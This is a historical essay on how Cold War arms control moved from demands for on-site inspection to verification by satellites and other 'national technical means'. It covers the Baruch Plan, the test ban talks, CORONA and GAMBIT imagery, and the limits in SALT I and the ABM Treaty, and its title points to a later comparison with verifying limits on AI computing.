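# Verifying arms limits by satellite instead of inspection: SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the case of AI compute

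## Why inspection blocked arms control, 1946–1963

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. In the first two decades of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over many such limits but agreed on few, and the talks repeatedly stalled over how each government would know that the other was complying. In 1972 they got around this problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced two agreements that did not provide for inspectors: an Interim Agreement on long-range nuclear missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on defences against such missiles. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other equipment, known as "national technical means". Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether governments could check limits on AI computing in a similar way.

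Monitoring means gathering evidence about what a state is doing with its weapons, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping the agreement. On-site inspection is a form of monitoring in which people or instruments go onto the other party's territory, so it needs that party's consent.

A government that detects a violation must still be able to respond to it. In the conference paper *The Faces of Verification*, the RAND Corporation analyst Perry (1977) argued that the United States needed early and unambiguous warning, because a government unsure of what it has seen will struggle to justify an expensive arms build-up, let alone military action. It may also have to reveal what it knows to make the other side stop, and so give away how it found out. The time available to respond also matters. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and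 Vaynman (2019) point to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. A battleship took years to build, so a rival who learned of one from spies or newspapers could still react before it sailed.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

From 1946, US negotiators held that an arms agreement without adequate controls was worthless, and that the controls had to work before any political agreement took effect. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, contrasts this with the Soviet demand to ban the bomb first. The Americans reasoned that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could hide weapons work that the United States could not. If both promised to disarm and nobody checked, a side that kept its promise would end up weaker than one that cheated. The Americans also had much more to gain from inspection, because little of what the United States did was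 secret and Soviet inspectors would have learned little from a visit.

That same imbalance gave the Soviet government a reason to refuse inspection. Inspectors who arrived before disarmament could report where its weapons were. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman quote a top secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose analysts thought that access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so help an attacker destroy Soviet forces before they could be used. The analysts added that the Soviet leadership did not want any authority on its soil that it did not control. Soviet diplomats had made the military argument openly in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations. They conceded that inspectors would need access to military sites, but warned that the information might damage national security until disarmament was complete.

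Historians have few internal Soviet papers on the subject, so much of this reading of Soviet motives rests on American analysis and public statements. Still, some evidence supports it. The Soviet Union accepted inspection under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where it had no comparable military secrets to lose. American officials also worried about their own secrets. CIA analysts wrote in 1951 that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman add that US governments sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for themselves, confident that the Soviet side would refuse and take the blame.

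The dispute began in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-member body set up to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. On 14 June 1946 the US delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed international control and inspection of nuclear production, with the United States keeping its bombs until the whole system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, and require states to destroy them within three months (Nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021). In December ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

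The 1946 talks on the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if the two sides had agreed on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on control. Molotov suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved on 9 November 1946. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

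The argument over which should come first continued after the plan failed. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air. The Soviet government rejected that as spying too.

### The nuclear test ban talks

By 1957 both governments were looking for a smaller first step, and a ban on nuclear test explosions seemed to be one. Most tests are hard to hide. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and the sound of one in the ocean travels a long way through the water. But a deep underground test can trap its debris, leaving only the shaking of the ground to detect. The United States showed this on 19 September 1957 with Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT) that was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the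 rock.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a technical history of a comprehensive test ban, explains the one test that experts accepted in 1958 for telling underground explosions from earthquakes. It used the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to arrive. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. One clear downward movement therefore marks an event as an earthquake. Upward movements prove much less, because the stations that would have recorded a downward one may be missing or too noisy to read.

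Small explosions were hard to pick out from the noise. The Rainier test's trace at a station in Alaska barely stood out from the background, and about ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves of similar size. Western experts also would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because switching a few wires in a seismograph would make it record an upward movement as a downward one.

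Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to design a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons and above. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted a control commission, on which every member had a veto, to decide each case.

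The compromise broke down after new data came in. In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, and American seismologists concluded that small tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had supposed. When the two sides' scientists met again in late 1959, they fitted different formulas to the same explosions. The American formula was *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviet one was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons.

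The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge below that. At one kiloton the American version gives 3.65 and the Soviet version 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than slightly stronger ones, so this half-unit gap greatly changed the number of earthquakes that a network would have to distinguish from tests. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. American physicists also presented a theory that a test in a large underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton one. Soviet scientists rejected the theory. Barth found that the experts divided by nationality on nearly every unresolved point, with the Americans stressing what a network would miss and the Soviet scientists what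 it would detect.

With the science in dispute, the diplomats bargained over a yearly quota of inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet side offered three against an American suggestion of 20, according to a chronology in *Time*, and in November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. It renewed the offer in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because of confusion over how many inspections Washington would accept. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an account of the Kennedy administration's arms control documents, notes that Dean and the deputy minister had talked informally and without an interpreter.

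The letters that followed show that the sites most in need of inspection could also be among the most secret. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution to stop inspectors from spying on their way to a site. Khrushchev wanted inspections only in earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that an unexplained tremor in a normally quiet region would be the most suspicious kind, but admitted that it might come from beside a highly sensitive defence installation. Khrushchev also offered three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, but all three were outside the most active earthquake areas, in places where they would have helped least to tell earthquakes from tests. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that inspection was in general unnecessary, and that he was conceding two or three visits only for the sake of agreement.

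By the spring the Americans had come down to seven inspections. In a joint letter of 15 April, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". Khrushchev also wanted to settle the number before the procedures, while the Western leaders would not fix a number until they knew what an inspection would consist of.

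Rough arithmetic suggests that neither quota could guarantee much. Suppose that 20 unidentified events occurred in a year, the low estimate from 1958, and that inspectors chose among them at random. A single secret test would have had a 15% chance of being inspected under a quota of three and a 35% chance under a quota of seven. With 100 events, the chances fall to 3% and 7%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events and a state that needed a series of tests would have run a higher risk. They still support the argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that no seismologist had derived either number, and that each reflected how much doubt a government was politically willing to accept.

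On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspection, and he withdrew his offer of two or three visits. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the envoys saw no use in arguing and replied that their governments would accept a ban limited to the three environments that did not need inspection. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

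The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 of them by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not hold back the superpowers' weapons development. They also find that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. No comprehensive ban followed, so the limits of seismology cannot have been the only obstacle.

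### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for impasses of this kind. In their model one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In each period an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state notices it with probability *τ*. A deal saves the two states the cost of an arms race or a war, and *S* stands for the total saving, out of which the watcher can reward compliance. *G* is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* discounts the future a little. A deal can hold if

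*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises *τ* and therefore the left side, so for any given temptation there is a minimum level of monitoring that will deter the other state from cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Where a state can meet it with its own spies, cameras and listening posts, the two sides can make what they call a "closed" deal, in which neither side admits inspectors.

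An "open" deal, in which the suspected state lets inspectors in, must also meet a security requirement. Inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating, and some of what they learn would help their own side win a war or an arms race. Past a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the bargain. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. Monitoring therefore has a maximum that security allows, as well as a minimum needed to detect cheating. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Without the maximum, the model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

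Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies, which were hard to tell from civilian industry and manpower without inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly stocked its forces were.

The 1963 test ban broadly fits the theory. Governments banned explosions in the air and the sea, which they could detect from far away, but not underground explosions, which required visits to verify. The theory explains the end of the bargaining less well, because it is hard to see what four more escorted visits a year would have exposed that the first three would not. Kennedy had to satisfy a sceptical Congress, and the American envoy in Moscow thought that Khrushchev's main concern that July was his quarrel with China. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic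 opposition to arms control mostly as a product of the trade-off, but in 1963 politics may have done much to block a wider ban independently of it.

Inspection quotas depended on the other side's permission, and Khrushchev could cancel one in a single conversation. The cap on inspections would matter less if each side could gather evidence without the other's consent. To limit missiles without inspectors, each government would need to count the other's missiles from outside the other's borders, reliably enough to deter cheating and early enough to respond.

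## Satellites make missiles countable and come to be tolerated, 1960–1968

When Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963, the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from space for almost three years. Before that, its U-2 spy planes had flown over the country at an altitude of about 21 km from 1956 until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down and Eisenhower stopped the flights. Satellites flew at 160 km or more, beyond the reach of air defences at the time, and covered far more ground.

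### A search camera and a close-look camera

CORONA, the first American programme of photographic satellites, was a secret joint project of the CIA and the Air Force. Pictures sent by radio were still too coarse to be much use, so the satellites carried film. Each one ejected its exposed film in a capsule, which fell back through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air near Hawaii. The first dozen launches failed. The first film recovered, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* (2022), the early satellites stayed up for about a day, and several more days could pass before photo-interpreters in Washington received the pictures.

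Ground resolution is roughly the size of the smallest object that shows up in a photograph. The first CORONA cameras had a resolution of about 12 m, enough to show an airfield or a large building. By 1967 CORONA's resolution was about 1.8 m, and interpreters could pick out aircraft and tanks but few of their technical details. They got those details from GAMBIT, a second type of satellite that first flew in July 1963. Its resolution was between 0.6 and 1.2 m at first and better than 0.6 m from 1966, which made its pictures about as good as the U-2's.

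GAMBIT could not replace CORONA, because its longer lens recorded more detail but covered less ground. In the mid-1960s a CORONA camera photographed a strip about 230 km wide and a GAMBIT camera one of about 22 km. The Soviet Union covered 22 million square kilometres, and a satellite came down when its film ran out, so a GAMBIT working alone might never have passed over a new building site. Interpreters therefore searched with CORONA, comparing each new set of pictures with the last to find changes such as a fresh clearing or a new railway spur. CORONA's pictures alone would often have left them arguing about what a site was for, but controllers could point a later GAMBIT at it. From GAMBIT's photographs, analysts could measure a missile or its launcher closely enough to estimate the missile's range. They checked the estimate against other intelligence, including intercepted telemetry, the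 performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

### Why silos were easy to count

In the 1960s the Soviet Union put most of its new intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, concrete-lined shafts with heavy doors that protected the missile from anything but a close hit. Silos were easy for satellite cameras to capture because they took more than a year to build and could not be moved afterwards. Builders had to dig a pit tens of metres deep, line it, lay roads and cables to it and put a fence around it.

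Soviet engineers also built to standard plans. They set out the SS-11, their most numerous ICBM, in groups of ten silos, and the much larger SS-9 in groups of six. The silos stood several kilometres apart so that one American warhead could not destroy two of them, and a support base with a railway connection served the whole complex. This spacing spread a recognisable pattern over a wide area. When interpreters found seven silos of an SS-11 group, they knew there were probably three more to find.

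Slow construction also gave the satellites many chances to photograph a silo. Suppose that cloud or darkness hides a site from half of all missions, and that eight missions fly during construction. The chance that all eight miss the site is (½)⁸, or about 0.4%. A missile on a lorry that stays in one place for a single mission has a 50% chance of going unseen. The 0.4% figure is somewhat optimistic, since cloud can sit over the same region for months and an interpreter can overlook a site on the film. But these failures would have to recur on every mission for a silo to stay hidden.

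Hiding a launcher on purpose was also difficult. In *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the physicist Allan Krass observed that evading a photographic satellite took either elaborate and often unreliable camouflage or more mobility than was practical for many weapons. A closed silo door did hide whether there was a missile underneath, so analysts were counting launchers rather than missiles.

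### From the missile gap to the 1968 estimate

The photographs' first effect was on an argument inside the United States. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and then used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In February of that year, a National Intelligence Estimate (the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies) forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961.

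When that date came, the agencies put the number at 50 to 100 launchers, with the Air Force arguing for more and the Army and Navy for far fewer. On 21 September 1961 they cut it to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four operational launchers, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, besides the pads at the test range. In the months before the September estimate, CORONA had photographed most of the suspected sites, and interpreters had not found the bases that the higher figures required. The early Soviet ICBM was so big that it had to travel by rail, which narrowed the search to land near railway lines. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported that the force was small. In October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead in nuclear strength, without explaining how the government knew.

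By 1968 analysts trusted satellite photographs enough to treat the absence of new missile sites in them as evidence that none had been built. The Space Review quotes an intelligence report from that year: "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." According to a later CIA history, the analysts were sure that any such complex would have appeared in CORONA's photographs. Failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. A search would have found a missile complex because it had dozens of silos and took a year or more to dig.

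The statement was narrower than it may sound. The Soviet Union was quickly adding silos to its existing complexes and had roughly 900 ICBM launchers by late 1968. Analysts could count these as they appeared, but their mid-decade forecasts had fallen well short of what the Soviet government later built. Photographs also could not always settle what a weapon could do. The CIA decided that the SA-5, a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was not a defence against ballistic missiles, but some in the US military kept arguing that the Soviet Union could upgrade it into one.

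Confidence in the count nevertheless led American officials to begin relaxing their demand for inspectors. Perry dates the change to 1965, when some US arms control officials concluded that their government could verify limits on missile launchers without on-site inspection. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested that the United States avoid the inspection problem by relying on "our own unilateral capability". By the summer of 1968 the government was privately ready to accept an agreement on those terms, although it officially kept asking for inspectors until 1970.

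### The argument over spying from space

All this depended on the Soviet Union not interfering with the satellites. American planners had worried about interference before they had a satellite to launch. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* (Gallagher and Steinbruner, 2008) describes a 1950 report in which RAND analysts predicted that Soviet leaders would regard the loss of secrecy as a serious violation of sovereignty. Since the satellites would at first fly too high to shoot down, the analysts saw three possible responses: legal and diplomatic protest, attacks on ground stations, or total war. They advised the government to prepare for the politics of satellites as carefully as it prepared the technology.

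The Eisenhower administration therefore planned to begin with a scientific satellite, which would set a precedent for flying over other countries. The Soviet Union set that precedent instead in October 1957, when Sputnik passed over much of the world without other countries' permission. The Pentagon official Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". In 1961 a delegate at the United Nations pointed out that no state had objected to satellites orbiting freely, and that governments seemed to agree tacitly that sovereignty stopped at the top of the airspace.

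Soviet lawyers could not easily argue that a country owned the space above it without limit, because Sputnik would then have violated the territory of every state it crossed. A paper in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites, describes Soviet writers looking for a theory that would make Sputnik legal and "space espionage" illegal. They eventually objected to what a satellite did rather than where it flew.

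Soraghan's law journal article *Reconnaissance Satellites* (1967) sorts the Soviet objections into two. The first was that reconnaissance was military, so it broke the principle that states should use space for peaceful purposes. The second was that collecting strategic information from inside another country was espionage wherever the observer was. American lawyers replied to the first that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, not non-military. They replied to the second that a satellite was outside anyone's territory, and that an open society was entitled to offset a closed society's advantage in keeping secrets. They often compared space to the high seas, from which any ship may observe a coast. This position committed them to accepting Soviet satellite observation of the United States, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963), Quarles had once said that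 the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites.

In 1962 the Soviet Union submitted to the United Nations a draft declaration of principles for space that condemned the use of satellites to gather intelligence. A newspaper report that September, *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, listed a ban on "espionage" cameras among the three main points in dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union. On 4 December the Hungarian delegate supported the Soviet draft. In the United Nations record, *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962), he complained that the United States had launched up to twenty reconnaissance satellites, according to the press, and had tried to keep them secret. If it believed it had a right to spy on other countries, he said, it had to accept that they could do the same.

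On 26 April 1962 the Soviet Union launched its first successful reconnaissance satellite, a Zenit, under the public name Kosmos 4, which did not reveal its purpose. Zenit had a closely related design to the Vostok spacecraft that had carried Yuri Gagarin, but it held cameras in place of the cosmonaut and returned both the cameras and the film to the ground.

The campaign continued for about another year. In May 1963 Soviet delegates still maintained that reconnaissance from space was illegal, though they had become vaguer about other military uses. They stopped insisting on a ban that autumn. In December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for space that did not mention reconnaissance, and neither did the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Soviet diplomats never announced a change of position, and in 1967 Soraghan described their position as "vague and possibly changing".

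### Why Moscow stopped objecting

The Soviet government never explained itself either, so every account of its motives is partly guesswork. It may have tolerated the satellites because it could not shoot them down. The political scientist Gerald Steinberg, whom Gallagher and Steinbruner cite, thought Soviet threats to do so were credible because a Soviet missile had reached the U-2. But the lowest satellites flew more than seven times higher than the U-2, and American intelligence had not taken the possibility very seriously in 1958. A nuclear warhead exploded in space might have disabled a satellite without a direct hit. The United States considered such a weapon and found that the electromagnetic pulse would damage its own satellites too, and the Soviet Union would have faced the same problem once it had satellites in orbit. Inability can explain Soviet restraint in the early years, but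 in 1968 the Soviet Union began testing a non-nuclear interceptor that could approach a satellite in orbit, and it still did not attack any American ones.

Krass thinks it most likely that Soviet leaders realised how useful such satellites would be to them. The Soviet Union did use them heavily. According to a CIA briefing written during the SALT talks, it had made about three times as many reconnaissance launches as the United States in the previous year, though that overstates the difference, because each Zenit came down after a week or two. What the Soviet Union learned from them is less obvious, given how little the United States concealed. Krass suggests that they were useful for watching crises and wars elsewhere and NATO exercises. Military planners would also have valued the exact positions of American missile silos. By 1964, according to an American specialist whom Soraghan quotes,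 Soviet writers were starting to describe even an attempt to inspect one of their military satellites as an act of preventive war, which suggests that the Soviet Union now had satellites it wanted to protect.

The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Soviet diplomats kept arguing against space espionage for more than a year after the first Zenit flew. Khrushchev, though, seems not to have minded satellites even before he had any that took useful pictures. When the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked him in May 1960 about cameras on a Soviet satellite then passing over France, he answered that he objected to aircraft, not satellites. This was easy for him to say because CORONA had not yet returned any film.

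Perry reports that in July 1963, while refusing inspectors for the test ban, Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could check a ban instead. The proposal gave him an answer to the charge that he was against all verification, although satellite photographs would have been a poor way to find underground explosions. He could hardly make it while his diplomats were calling the same satellites criminal. Both governments also wanted calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis. That may explain why the Soviet campaign against the satellites ended in 1963 and not when Zenit first flew.

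American silence made it easier for the Soviet Union to stop objecting to reconnaissance satellites. The Kennedy administration ordered officials in 1961 to stop discussing the satellites in public, and no president admitted that the United States was photographing the Soviet Union from space until Jimmy Carter in 1978. The Soviet government therefore never had to respond to an American boast about photographing its territory, and Krass thinks the silence probably helped Soviet officials who wanted to treat satellites differently from aircraft. It can hardly have been meant to hide the satellites' existence from Moscow, whose allies were publicly counting them at the United Nations.

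The CIA briefing supports him. It says the Soviets were "very anxious" that nobody discuss the subject and would not explicitly agree to anything that might seem to infringe their territorial sovereignty. The briefing admits that the agency had its own reasons to prefer silence, because some details of the programme had to stay secret for it to remain effective. Still, Soviet behaviour fits this account, as Moscow tolerated the satellites for decades without ever formally consenting to them. Silence alone would not have been enough, since the Americans had been just as quiet about the U-2 and Khrushchev had made the most of shooting it down. But by late 1963 he had satellites of his own and no good way to stop the American ones.

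### Vela and the phrase "national technical means"

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was the first treaty that satellites monitored. The United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force, and was open about their purpose. They orbited more than 100,000 km up, on opposite sides of the Earth, and carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion releases. Air soon absorbs X-rays, but they travel freely through space, so a secret test there would be detectable from very far away.

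From 1967, new Vela satellites also had light sensors that could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. A nuclear fireball flashes twice. Its shock wave heats the air in front of it until the air becomes opaque and hides the fireball. A fraction of a second later, the air cools and clears, and the light comes through again. Few natural events produce a similar double flash. But when a Vela recorded one over the far South Atlantic in September 1979, a White House panel decided it was probably not a nuclear test, and many intelligence analysts disagreed.

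The phrase that the two governments eventually used for all such equipment also came out of the test ban talks. In September 1961, Kennedy's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* offered to ban atmospheric tests without new controls, because the two Western governments were ready to rely on "existing means of detection". Soviet negotiators wanted to apply the same reasoning to underground tests. In the minutes of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which met in Geneva from 1962, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that his government had carried out an unannounced underground test to prove that the Americans could detect one with their own national systems, and that the US Atomic Energy Commission had reported the explosion almost the same day. This supported his argument, but one detected test was weak evidence that the Americans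 could detect the smaller ones that worried their seismologists. In another ENDC session, the US delegate, Arthur Dean, dismissed the Soviet approach as relying on "so-called" national means of detection.

"National means" was in common use at Geneva by 1963. Perry attributes the word "technical" to the Soviet side and writes that the full phrase entered the Limited Test Ban Treaty that year. That is a mistake, because the treaty had no verification regime, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Krass and the Federation of American Scientists agree that the ABM Treaty of 1972 was the first treaty to contain the words "national technical means of verification". The CIA briefing shows that officials had settled on nearly the same wording before the talks ended.

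The negotiators deliberately left the term "national technical means of verification" undefined. Neither the ABM Treaty nor the accompanying Interim Agreement contains the word "satellite", so the Soviet government could sign both without saying in writing that it agreed to be photographed.

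## Choosing limits that satellites could check, 1969–1972

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the American and Soviet missile forces were growing in different ways. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. It was now fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs yet but was adding about 200 ICBMs a year. Its ICBM force grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, and its submarine launchers quadrupled.

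Satellites could detect the Soviet build-up because every new silo began as a large hole in the ground. The United States was replacing existing missiles with MIRVed ones in the same silos, which satellites could not detect. The 1972 agreements limited silos but not MIRVs.

### The limits in the two agreements

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement was to last five years. An official narrative reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it a holding action, meant to give time for further talks. Neither side could start building fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but both could finish those already under active construction. The agreement gave no number for either side's ICBM launchers.

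The Interim Agreement did give numbers for submarines, in a protocol published with the main text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Above a starting level of 656 American and 740 Soviet launchers, each new launcher had to replace an old one, either on an older submarine or among ICBM launchers of a type deployed before 1964. This allowed the United States 54 replacements and the Soviet Union 210. Each country had to begin dismantling the old launchers when the new submarine started its sea trials, and both steps took place in the open.

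Negotiators also tried to stop either side from replacing small missiles with much bigger ones. The agreement banned converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, such as the Soviet SS-9. But the delegations never agreed on how big a missile had to be to count as heavy. On the day of the signing, the Americans announced that they would count any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light one, a definition the Soviet side did not accept. The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10–15%. Photo interpreters could estimate a silo's size from a sharp photograph, especially while it was open for rebuilding, but they seldom saw the missile that went into it.

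The silo rule was looser than it seems from its percentages. Making a cylindrical silo 15% wider and 15% deeper increases its volume by about 52%, since 1.15³ is 1.52. Widening alone adds 32%. A missile also doesn't have to fill its silo, so engineers could fit a larger missile in an existing silo without enlarging it.

The ABM Treaty had no expiry date and was stricter. According to the Department of State, it allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 km and contain up to 100 launchers, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at the launch sites. An agreed statement in the Federation of American Scientists collection required the centres of the two areas to be at least 1,300 km apart, so that a state could not join them into one larger defence. These limits left room for what each side already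 had. The Soviet Union had a small system around Moscow, and the United States was building at two missile fields, of the 12 sites it had originally planned.

The treaty also limited radars, which an ABM system needs to track incoming warheads and guide its interceptors. A state could have two large phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) and 18 smaller ones in the missile-field area, according to the text in Russian Life (2012). Interceptors could be produced quickly, but a large radar takes years to build and is hard to disguise, so limiting radars gave early warning of a wider defence.

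The limit on interceptors covered only those at launch sites. Satellites could not count spares in a warehouse, but spares would matter little if each launcher could fire only once in an attack. The treaty therefore banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at a time or reload rapidly, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains. An agreed statement extended the ban to interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

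That last rule limited something satellites could not see. They could not count the warheads on either an interceptor or an ICBM, yet the negotiators banned multiple warheads on interceptors and did not ban them on ICBMs. The interceptor ban was easier to agree on because neither government had multiple-warhead interceptors to give up.

The treaty also prohibited giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, but photographs could not always show whether a missile had that ability, as with the SA-5. The drafters therefore relied partly on testing. The treaty's text, at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, counts an interceptor as an ABM interceptor if a state built it for that purpose or if it is "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The United States added its own list of suspicious tests, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile at an incoming warhead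 or using an anti-aircraft radar to track one. Tests happen in the open and can give off signals, so intelligence agencies had some chance of detecting them.

### Counting launchers without Soviet figures

SALT I limited launchers because they were the part of a missile force that stayed still in the open. A country could build more missiles than it had silos and store the extra ones under a roof, where no outsider could count them. But a stored missile is of little use in the first hours of a war without a launcher ready to fire it, so the number of launchers was a fair guide to how many missiles a country could fire at once.

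The launcher count was a much worse guide to how many targets the country could hit. The new American Minuteman III carried three warheads, so one silo could threaten three targets and still count as one launcher. In *Breakout*, a 1976 draft report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the RAND analyst Harris warned that negotiators were tempted to limit what they could verify even when other things mattered more to the strategic balance. The agency had already acknowledged publicly that limits on the number of weapons were usually easier to check than limits on their quality.

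Harris's criticism fits the offensive limits better than the defensive ones. An ABM system needs interceptors, launchers and large radars, all of which satellites could find, and the ABM Treaty capped them at a level far too low to defend a whole country. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons let each side increase its striking power while the number of launchers barely changed.

The ban on new ICBM launchers covered only fixed ones. The United States had wanted to prohibit mobile land-based ICBMs altogether. A complete ban is easier to monitor by satellite than a ceiling, because a single photograph of a deployed mobile launcher would prove a violation, whereas checking a ceiling requires a full count. The Soviet delegation would not agree, and on 20 May 1972 the Americans withdrew the proposal. They stated instead that they would regard any deployment of mobile launchers as inconsistent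 with the agreement's objectives, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

American officials had been unsure about mobile missiles from the start. In September 1969 a group of senior officials reviewed a study of what the United States could verify, and they asked for more work on its estimate of how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union could deploy before anyone noticed. An officer's notes on the meeting survive as the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969). According to these notes, Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, also asked how anyone could verify a limit on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, and as far as the officer knew, nobody answered him.

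The Americans had to rely on their own count of Soviet fixed launchers because the Soviet delegation gave no figures for its missile forces. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, stated for the record that the United States had 41 missile submarines with 656 launchers, but he gave no total for the Soviet side.

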